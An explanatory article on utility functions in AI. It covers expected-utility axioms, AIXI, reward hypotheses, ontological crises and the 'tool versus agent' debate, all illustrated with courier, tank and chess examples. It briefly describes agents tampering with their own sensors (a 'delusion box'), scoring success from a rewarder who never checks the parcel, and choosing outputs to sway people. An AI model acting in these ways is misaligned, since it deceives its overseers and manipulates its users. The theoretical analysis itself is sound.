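# Utility functions in AI: how maximising a quantity differs from computing it

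## What is a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe the choices of people and firms. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to state precisely what an artificial agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) is trying to bring about.

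Maximising a quantity is different from computing it, though the two are easy to confuse. A weather service computes tomorrow's temperature but does nothing to raise it. An agent that maximises a utility function chooses actions for their likely effects on the world, and it may never output or store a utility. To explain how this is possible, this section starts where decision theory does, with preferences rather than numbers.

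### From rankings to numbers

A courier robot can deliver a parcel on time, late or broken, and it prefers on time to late and late to broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that a ranking like this must meet before numbers can describe it. The ranking must be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning that it never runs in a circle. These conditions are enough if the set of outcomes is finite. Any numbers in the right order can then describe the robot's ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 1,000, 2 and −7. Economists call such an assignment of numbers an ordinal utility function, because only the order of the numbers carries information.

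If a delivery robot knows what each action leads to, it only needs to rank the outcomes. But real routes have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one route delivers the parcel on time four days in five and breaks it on the fifth, while another always delivers it late. Knowing that late delivery ranks between on-time delivery and a broken parcel is not enough to decide which route is better. The robot also needs to know how much worse late delivery is than on-time delivery, compared with how much worse a broken parcel is.

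In the 1940s most economists held that preferences only rank options. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that choices involving gambles could also show how far apart the options are. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This person is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that a coin toss will fill with tea or milk. Choosing the coffee shows that the step from milk up to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee up to tea, without anyone having to ask how strongly the person feels about the drinks.

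Varying the odds of a gamble lets us measure how much the robot values a late delivery relative to the other two outcomes. The robot chooses between a certain late delivery and a gamble in which the delivery arrives on time with probability p and broken otherwise. It prefers the gamble when p is 1 and the late delivery when p is 0, and it is indifferent somewhere in between. If that point is p = 0.7, and we assign a utility of 0 to broken and 1 to on time, then late has a utility of 0.7.

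### The axioms and the theorem

This procedure gives consistent answers only if the agent's preferences over gambles fit together. Four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, say what fitting together means. In the modern wording, where L, M and N stand for any gambles (a certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1), they are:

- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
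- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as the same mixture of M with N, whatever N is and whatever the odds, so long as L and M keep some chance of occurring.

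Independence is the hardest axiom to understand from its wording. Suppose a closed bridge will make the parcel late on 30% of days, whichever of two routes the robot takes. Under independence, those days should not affect which route it prefers. Fishburn and Wakker recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom, but assumed it implicitly by applying the mixing of probabilities to whole classes of equally good gambles instead of single gambles. The omission caused years of confusion. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of a journal.

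According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over gambles obey the axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. This is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Any two such functions for the same agent differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant.

The courier shows why this works. Consider a route that is on time half the time and late the other half. The robot is indifferent between late and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of on time and a 0.3 chance of broken, so independence allows a swap of one for the other. After the swap the route is a gamble between on time and broken alone, with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of on time. The same trick reduces every route to a single probability of the best outcome, and the better route is the one with the higher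 probability. Those probabilities are the expected utilities. (The swap also assumes that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is worth the same as the single gamble with the same overall odds. Some textbooks list this as a fifth axiom.)

All of the axioms are open to dispute. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable, because it requires the agent to rank every conceivable gamble, including ones it will never face. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for £10. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

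The independence axiom has been criticised the most, largely because of an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller.

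So the theorem is not trivial, since some ordinary patterns of choice violate its axioms. It establishes what follows if an agent obeys the axioms, but not whether a rational agent must obey them.

### Expected utility, max and argmax

For an action a that can lead to various outcomes o, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Let the courier have three routes to choose from. Route A is on time with probability 0.8 and breaks the parcel with probability 0.2. Route B is always late. Route C is on time half the time and late half the time. With on time at 1, late at 0.7 and broken at 0:

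- EU(A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- EU(B) = 1 × 0.7 = 0.70
- EU(C) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

The robot takes route C.

The max of a set of scores is the highest score, in this case 0.85. The argmax is the option with that score, in this case route C. A utility maximiser is a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, exactly or approximately. To do this it needs the argmax, though it may also compute the max as a by-product.

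The formula also needs probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took as given. A courier in a real city has only its own estimates of the traffic. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this case in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage's axioms are stronger, and that an agent that satisfies them acts as if it had both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which its choices determine together.

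### What the size of a utility means

Suppose an engineer replaces the courier's u with 10u + 5. The outcomes "on time", "late" and "broken" are now worth 15, 12 and 5. Every expected utility changes, but the robot still chooses the same route. If the engineer instead squares the original u, the outcomes are worth 1, 0.49 and 0. They keep their order, but the robot changes its route.

| Route | Possible outcomes | With u | With 10u + 5 | With u² |
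|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on time, 20% broken | 0.80 | 13 | 0.80 |
| B | always late | 0.70 | 12 | 0.49 |
| C | 50% on time, 50% late | 0.85 | 13.5 | 0.745 |
| Route taken | | C | C | A |

Squaring matters because it changes the utility of a late delivery relative to the other two outcomes. Route C beats route A only while that utility is above 0.6, and squaring lowers it below that. The original robot would swap a certain late delivery for a gamble only if the gamble offered better than a 70% chance of arriving on time. The new robot would accept any chance above 49%. It will run a larger risk of breaking the parcel to avoid being late, so it has different preferences, even though it ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

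The ratio between gaps in utility does not change when the scale does. With both u and 10u + 5, the gap between on time and late is three sevenths of the gap between late and broken (0.3 against 0.7, and 3 against 7). Squaring u changes that ratio to slightly more than one (0.51 against 0.49). Temperature works the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit reading for the same weather. It makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The multiplier must be positive. Multiplying the courier's utilities by −1 would make it take route B, the worst of the three by its old preferences.

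The absolute size of a utility therefore has no meaning. If an engineer multiplies every utility by a billion, the robot drives exactly the same routes with no more effort than before. Utilities also can't be compared across agents without further assumptions. A courier with an expected utility of 13.5 is not doing better than one with 0.85, and the two in the table have identical preferences.

The same reasoning explains why money makes a poor utility function for most people. Many would refuse an even bet to win or lose £5,000, although the average gain is zero. Expected utility theory accounts for this by having each extra pound add less utility than the one before, so losing £5,000 lowers utility more than winning £5,000 raises it. The shape of u must then represent an agent's whole attitude to risk. Stefánsson describes critics who find this too restrictive. In their view, two people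 could agree on the odds of a bet and on how good each result would be, but still differ over whether to take it because one of them dislikes gambling itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that their axioms leave no room for a separate "utility of gambling".

### Utility, reward, value and loss

Work on AI uses several other numbers that are easy to mistake for utilities. A utility ranks an outcome. A reward is a score that a learning system receives for what it did, during training or operation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a value estimate is a prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. A loss function measures how far a model's outputs are from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model to reduce that distance.

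The lecture slides *Utilities and rationality*, from a 2025 university course on AI, compare rewards to homework and midterm grades, and utility to the final grade. A designer can, for instance, define the utility of an outcome as the sum of the rewards along the way, perhaps with later rewards counting for less, but the mathematics does not require this.

A reported value is any number that a program prints, stores or displays, whether or not anything acts on it. If the courier's screen shows "0.85" to a dispatcher, that figure is a reported value and not the courier's utility function, which is about parcels.

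### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The function exists because someone who knows the agent's preferences can construct it, which is why careful writers say that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. As Stefánsson explains, the utility is a numerical description of the preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent would recognise.

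Philosophers disagree about what a utility function represents. Some hold that a person's utility function measures something real, such as the strength of a desire. Others treat it as only a convenient summary of preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views because it concerns how an agent ranks gambles, not the process that produces the ranking.

*Utilities and rationality* describes two ways to build an agent. A designer can supply a utility function and let the agent work out what to do, or can specify the right behaviour for each situation directly. According to the slides, the second method can produce a perfectly rational agent that never represents a utility. For example, two courier robots might work from the same depot. Each morning, one multiplies probabilities by utilities and takes the route with the highest total. The other looks up the day's odds in a table that an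 engineer filled in years ago and takes the route listed there. If the engineer did the sums correctly, both robots make the same choice every day and the same function u represents them both, although only the first robot contains it.

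## How is a utility function written down for an artificial agent?

Unlike a courier robot that chooses once among three routes with known probabilities for each outcome, a robot at work makes thousands of choices and has to estimate the probabilities itself. Each choice also affects what it sees next. Its designer has to decide what the utility function takes as input, because the robot receives only camera images and sensor readings, not descriptions such as "on time", "late" or "broken".

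### The loop of action and observation

The standard model of an agent is a loop. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment responds with a perception. Both the action and the response may depend on everything the agent has done and perceived so far. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and perceptions up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

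A history leaves out whatever the agent cannot perceive. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, therefore distinguishes the history from the trajectory, which also includes the hidden state of the world at every step. If a vase cracks inside a sealed parcel, the crack is part of the trajectory but not of the courier's history.

### The general agent equation

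Hutter wrote an equation for an agent that plans ahead in this loop. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a version that works for many different utility functions. It has three main ingredients:

- a utility function u, which gives each history a number;
- a prior ρ (the Greek letter rho), which gives a probability to every environment the agent considers possible, where an environment is a program that takes in actions and puts out observations;
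- a horizon function w, which sets how much the utility at each future step counts.

Write ha for the history h followed by the action a, and hao for the same history followed by the observation o. The agent takes the action with the highest value v:

chosen action = argmax over a of v(ha)

The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities:

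v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

To find these probabilities, the agent discards every environment that would have produced observations different from those in its history, then uses the prior weights of the remaining environments. It learns only in this step.

The value of a history that ends in a new observation is its own utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action from there:

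v(h) = w × u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

Because v appears on both sides, the calculation runs forward through every possible future until the horizon weights reach zero or become negligible.

Suppose the courier can take a shortcut or the main road, and it considers two environments possible. In one, with prior probability 0.6, the shortcut is smooth and the parcel arrives on time. In the other, with probability 0.4, the shortcut is so rough that the parcel breaks. The main road makes the parcel late in both. Let u score the latest delivery as before, with 1 for on time, 0.7 for late and 0 for broken. If only the next delivery counts:

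- v(shortcut) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- v(main road) = 1 × 0.7 = 0.7

The robot takes the main road.

Now suppose the horizon covers two deliveries with equal weight. Taking the shortcut first reveals which environment is the real one. If the shortcut is smooth, the robot takes it again, for a total of 2. If it is rough, the robot switches to the main road, for a total of 0.7. The value of starting with the shortcut is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.48. Starting with the main road reveals nothing, so the best total is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The robot now takes the shortcut, although u and ρ are the same as before. It explores without being programmed to, because what it learns on the first delivery improves its choice on the second.

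In the equation, the agent uses max to forecast its later choices and argmax to select the action it takes now. Values such as 1.48 are intermediate results, and the environment receives only the action.

Ring and Orseau produce four different agents from this equation by changing only u and w.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | A fixed number, all equally |
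| Goal-seeking | 1 if the agent reaches its goal at this step, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers improbable histories because they rule out the most environments.

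### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a reinforcement-learning agent. Hutter splits each of its perceptions into an observation and a reward, and defines its utility as the sum of its future rewards. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. This weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. AIXI needs no advance knowledge of its surroundings, as long as some program could compute them.

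Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation exactly. Hutter describes a limited version that only considers programs up to a certain length, but each extra bit of length doubles its computing time. Researchers use AIXI as a theoretical standard instead. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. A weakness of this standard is that it depends on which of many universal priors is chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that with a bad choice, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour.

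### What the function takes as input

A designer who wants vases to arrive intact would like a utility function that takes the state of the world as input, because the state includes the vase. The agent never sees the state, so it has to infer from its history which states are likely and average the utility over them. The designer also has to write the function in terms of the agent's model of the world. If the agent learned that model from experience, the model's variables may mean nothing to a human.

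A function of the observation history avoids both difficulties, since the agent has its full history. But two situations that look the same to the agent get the same utility, so a cracked vase in an undamaged box counts as a success. The designer must also describe success as a pattern in sensor data, and an agent that can alter its own sensors might produce the pattern without succeeding. Ring and Orseau call any mechanism that allows this a "delusion box".

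Levine shows that a utility function over observations can also be written as a probability distribution. For any bounded utility u, there is a distribution g such that u equals the logarithm of g plus a constant. The courier's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 correspond to probabilities of roughly 47%, 35% and 17%. A robot that maximises the expected logarithm of g still prefers an on-time delivery every time, rather than trying to match these probabilities.

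AIXI receives its reward as part of each observation, so its designers don't have to describe success as a sensor pattern. A person or a device outside the agent judges each step and sends a number. Hutter wanted this because humans will be part of the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But somebody must supply correct rewards for as long as the agent runs. The utility function also refers only to the signal, so the cracked vase again counts as a success if the person sending the rewards never opens the parcel.

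### When the agent's description of the world changes

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the computer scientist Peter de Blanc objected to reward-based utility. He argued that a reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers care about, and that the utility function should refer to those changes directly. Such a function depends on an ontology, the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything.

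De Blanc describes an agent that understands the world through classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until something translates its old utility function into the terms of the new model. A utility function defined over observations does not have this problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same.

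De Blanc proposed translating the function through a map φ (phi), which matches each state s of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities:

new utility of s = Σ φ(old state | s) × old utility of that state

The map should let each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc wrote a program that searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

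In the test case, an agent believes its corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The program matched the two ends of the new corridor to those of the old one, and matched the middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

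The method gives less clear results for other goals. If the agent's goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, a value no designer chose. Even for the original goal, de Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, the right place might be one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. We cannot tell from the structure of the two models what the designer meant. The method also works only for small models with the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc presented it as a first step towards a solution.

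### A utility function outside the agent

In all of these designs the utility function is part of the agent's own calculation, but it doesn't have to be. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a utility function over the history of world states and describes it as "external to the agent and its environment". This function specifies the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents may contain a representation of it, but the definition does not require one.

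This changes what the function can take as input. A designer can open a parcel and look at the vase, so the function can refer to the vase even if the robot cannot detect cracks. But the designer has to work out in advance which program will do well.

Russell and Subramanian reached this position by thinking about computing time. No real machine can always take the action with the highest expected utility in a complicated environment, because the calculation takes time and the world does not wait. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore apply the argmax to programs instead of actions:

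best program = argmax over programs l that run on machine M of V(l)

Here V(l) is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l. They call such a program bounded-optimal.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail and has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for choosing a bin, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program is the 5-second procedure on its own. Like the courier robot that looks up its route in a table, this program contains no utilities. The same symbol u can therefore describe a calculation inside the agent or the standard a designer used to choose the agent, and a reader cannot tell which from the mathematics alone.

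### When can a reward express a goal?

Designers usually convey a goal to a learning system through rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It starts with preferences over histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. The designer can always express u as a reward by setting the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes u. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history.

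This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it can require a complete memory of the past. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

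u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ exist such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The paper comes with a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

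Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that a designer sometimes can't convey a task to a learning agent through any choice of reward function. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A smaller example shows why. Bob visits room 1 and then room 2, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants exactly one red press. A Markov reward gives each button in each room a fixed score, whatever Bob does in the other room. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red together use each of the four scores once, as do red-then-red and blue-then-blue. The two patterns Alice wants therefore have the same combined score as the two she doesn't, so they cannot each score higher than both of the others. Alice's preference violates the fifth axiom because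 blue is better in room 2 after red, and red is better after blue. No single factor between 0 and 1 can make the same gap in value between the buttons favour blue in one case and red in the other.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checking whether any Markov reward could pick out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm makes this check efficiently and returns a suitable reward if one exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know where Bob will operate.

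Bowling and colleagues think these examples show less than they seem to. In some of them, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Both policies lead to the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues do not count a preference between them as a goal. For tasks like the one with the buttons, the designer can make a Markov reward sufficient by including more of the past in each observation. A Markov reward can express the button task if Bob's observation in room 2 includes the colour he pressed in room 1.

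Goals with a minimum requirement are harder to accommodate. Suppose a courier company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than 10 a month on average. It is considering three plans:

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Parcels broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 500 | 5 |
| Fast | 900 | 20 |
| Careful | 600 | 0 |

The company prefers Steady to Fast, because Fast breaks too many parcels. If a coin toss decides between each of those plans and Careful, Steady-or-Careful delivers 550 parcels on average, while Fast-or-Careful delivers 750 and breaks an average of 10, which the rule allows. The company therefore prefers Fast-or-Careful, which reverses its original preference. This violates the independence axiom, so no reward that an agent maximises in expectation can represent the goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025)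 argues that biological drives have this form, since an animal needs enough food and enough warmth, not the highest total of the two. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines other types of task that are difficult to capture with a reward, including ones in which the agent should avoid risk.

Bowling and colleagues accept that goals like the courier company's break their axioms. This counts against the reward hypothesis only if a reasonable goal can violate independence, and people have disagreed about that since Allais.

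Designers keep using Markov rewards partly because efficient planning and learning algorithms exist for them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list more expressive alternatives, such as temporal logic formulas, which can require one event to come before another. They compare a reward function to a sentence and treat the ranking of policies it produces as its meaning. Different reward functions can have the same meaning, just as different utility functions can represent the same preferences.

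Small changes to a reward function can also alter its meaning by accident. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a bonus for each day's improvement on the day before. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the best policy is to repeatedly improve and slip back. All of these results concern what a reward function ranks highest, which may differ from what a system trained on it learns to pursue.

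### AIXI without rewards

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories, including infinite ones, so the environment needs to supply only observations. They suggest that letting users specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent may be desirable for safety. Because the function takes histories as input, it cannot distinguish a cracked vase from a sound one if both produce the same observations.

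Allowing more utility functions lets in some that have no argmax. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can press a button once, at any step t, for a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and at step 10 gives 0.9. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives more, but never pressing gives 0, so there is no best policy. They exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of a history must almost determine its utility, whatever happens afterwards. They prove that a best policy then exists.

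AIXI's prior causes another difficulty because it includes programs that produce observations for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. A utility function over whole histories must therefore handle predictions that break off partway. Researchers have usually interpreted the break as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent can consider every possible continuation and assume the worst one.

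Whether the agent treats a stop in its predictions as death or as ignorance can change what it does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each use carries a one-in-two chance that the predictions stop before the payment arrives. Payments count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If a stop means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If a stop means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is a payment of 1 at every step from then on, because no smaller payment exists in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better.

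The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, as in many standard versions of AIXI. For other utility functions, the designer must choose between the readings. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a break in the predictions tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

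## What separates a program that reports a value from one that acts to increase it?

AIXI finishes each round of calculation by sending an action to its environment. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched a program that makes a similar calculation but finishes by showing the result to a person. Karnofsky was discussing by email with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, whether a very capable AI would need to act on the world at all. In outline, the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) works like this:

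```
u = a utility function built from the user's request
for each possible action a:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
    if u(outcome) beats the best score so far, remember a
report(the remembered action)
```

Here "predict" is the world model, which works out what would follow from each action. Karnofsky assumed that the data and the list of possible actions stay fixed while the program runs. The report function splits the best action into steps and displays the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky compared the program to Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. A user who dislikes the route can add a constraint and get another.

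The loop keeps the highest utility so far only to compare it with the next one. It passes the argmax to the last line.

Five days earlier, Karnofsky had described a reporting program with two lines, one that predicts the outcome of a hypothetical action and one that prints the prediction. It has no utility function and no loop, so its user has to think of an action, read the prediction, judge whether the outcome is good, and repeat with another action. The longer program does all of that and leaves the user to decide only whether to go ahead.

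Karnofsky returned to the subject in a 2012 essay criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The relevant part, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, divides AI programs into tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky concludes that a tool has no instruction to maximise P, and that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error.

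### One utility function in three programs

Take a water tank, and let u be 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is not. At the moment the tank is half empty, and a closed valve separates it from the mains. If the valve opens, the tank will be full in an hour with probability 0.9, because the mains pressure sometimes fails. If the valve stays shut, rain will fill the tank with probability 0.2. An engineer puts u into three programs:

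- A gauge applies u to the present water level and prints the result, which is 0.
- An adviser predicts the possible outcomes of each action, averages their utilities, and prints "open valve 0.9, wait 0.2", with the better action first.
- An agent makes the same calculation as the adviser and then opens the valve.

The engineer now replaces u with 1 − u, which is 1 when the tank is not full. The gauge prints 1, and the water level stays the same. The adviser now recommends waiting, printing "wait 0.8, open valve 0.1", but this affects the tank only if somebody follows the recommendation. The agent leaves the valve shut, and the chance of a full tank in an hour falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

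Rescaling u to 10u + 5, which left the courier's route unchanged, changes the numbers on both displays, but the agent still opens the valve.

| Program | With u | With 1 − u | With 10u + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | prints 0 | prints 1 | prints 5 |
| Adviser | prints "open valve 0.9, wait 0.2" | prints "wait 0.8, open valve 0.1" | prints "open valve 14, wait 7" |
| Agent | opens the valve | leaves the valve shut | opens the valve |

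The gauge produces nothing except a number, so any change to the number is a change to its whole output.

What a gauge computes depends partly on its reader. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, point out that one physical system can often count as performing several computations, depending on how an observer matches its states to the variables of a computation. If the gauge is a needle on a dial, the engineer can make it report 1 − u instead of u by swapping the labels 0 and 1, but swapping the labels on the agent's display would not affect the valve.

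### Searching and executing

The agent does two things that the gauge does not. It searches, meaning that it applies u to predicted states and uses the scores to select an action, and it then executes that action. The adviser searches but does not execute the action.

A program can predict and score the outcomes of actions without selecting one. For example, it might list every action alphabetically with its score. A reader can easily pick the higher of two scores, but nobody could read a list of a billion, so a useful program has to do the selecting itself when there are that many actions.

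In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, emphasised how much an adviser and an agent have in common. He counted four components of Karnofsky's program whose workings nobody had explained: one works out what the user wants, one models the world, one selects a plan, and one explains the plan to the user. An agent needs only the first three. Yudkowsky therefore expected that the insides of the two kinds of system "would look a lot more similar than the outsides".

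Selecting a plan is harder than Karnofsky's loop suggests, because the loop checks every possible action. Yudkowsky noted that Google Maps does not check every route. A programmer would more likely use A*, a standard algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore the most promising partial routes first. If A* is too slow, weighted A* is faster but guarantees only that its route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest route's length. The recommendation then depends on the search method as well as on u.

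Karnofsky was right that an adviser has no instruction to make P large in the world, and the tank stays half empty while the adviser runs. But part of the adviser does maximise, because it searches for the action that would make P largest. Tallinn had already remarked in the emails that almost every AI system contains parts with an explicit instruction to maximise something.

Tallinn also suggested that turning the reporting program into an agent would be "rather trivial". A short "master function" could keep calling the predictor and carry out whichever action scored best. For the tank, this function is a single line of code that opens the valve. Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right, but was less sure that a program able only to send packets of data could achieve as much as a well-funded human. Whether the ease of conversion makes reporting systems unsafe or unstable is a separate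 question.

### When the message is the action

An advisory program can become an agent without gaining control of the valve, because printing a message also affects the world. Whether it does depends on which event's consequences the program predicts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* distinguished predicting what happens if humans carry out an action from predicting what happens if the program outputs that action.

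Suppose the tank has a caretaker who distrusts computers and does the opposite of what the screen recommends 80% of the time. The adviser takes no account of this. It compares a future in which the valve opens with one in which it stays shut, and recommends opening it. A different program could score each message by its effect on the tank:

- printing "open valve": 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34
- printing "wait": 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

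This program prints "wait" because the caretaker will then probably open the valve. It is an agent that acts through a screen, though it looks like an adviser. It uses u to score the predicted effects of each possible output, then prints the output with the highest score.

Designers could accidentally build a program that acts to increase a value while trying to improve one that only reports it. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its full reason for recommending a move would be a tree of billions of move sequences, which no human could read. A program that explains its recommendations therefore needs some standard for choosing a short explanation from many possible ones. It is still only reporting if it chooses the explanation that best matches its calculation, but if it chooses the one that will leave the user with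 the most accurate beliefs, it is selecting words for their effect on a person, even though the aim sounds harmless.

### A chess program

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) separates scoring a position from choosing a move. Its rough formula, f, measures how good a position is for White. A queen counts as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and the formula subtracts Black's total from White's. It also makes small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side has. A king counts as 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain.

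A program that applies the scoring function f to the current position and prints the score only reports a value, which does not help White. To choose a move, Shannon applied f to the positions that White's possible moves would lead to. The simplest version selects the move that leads to the highest score. A better version also considers Black's replies and assumes that Black will choose the one with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

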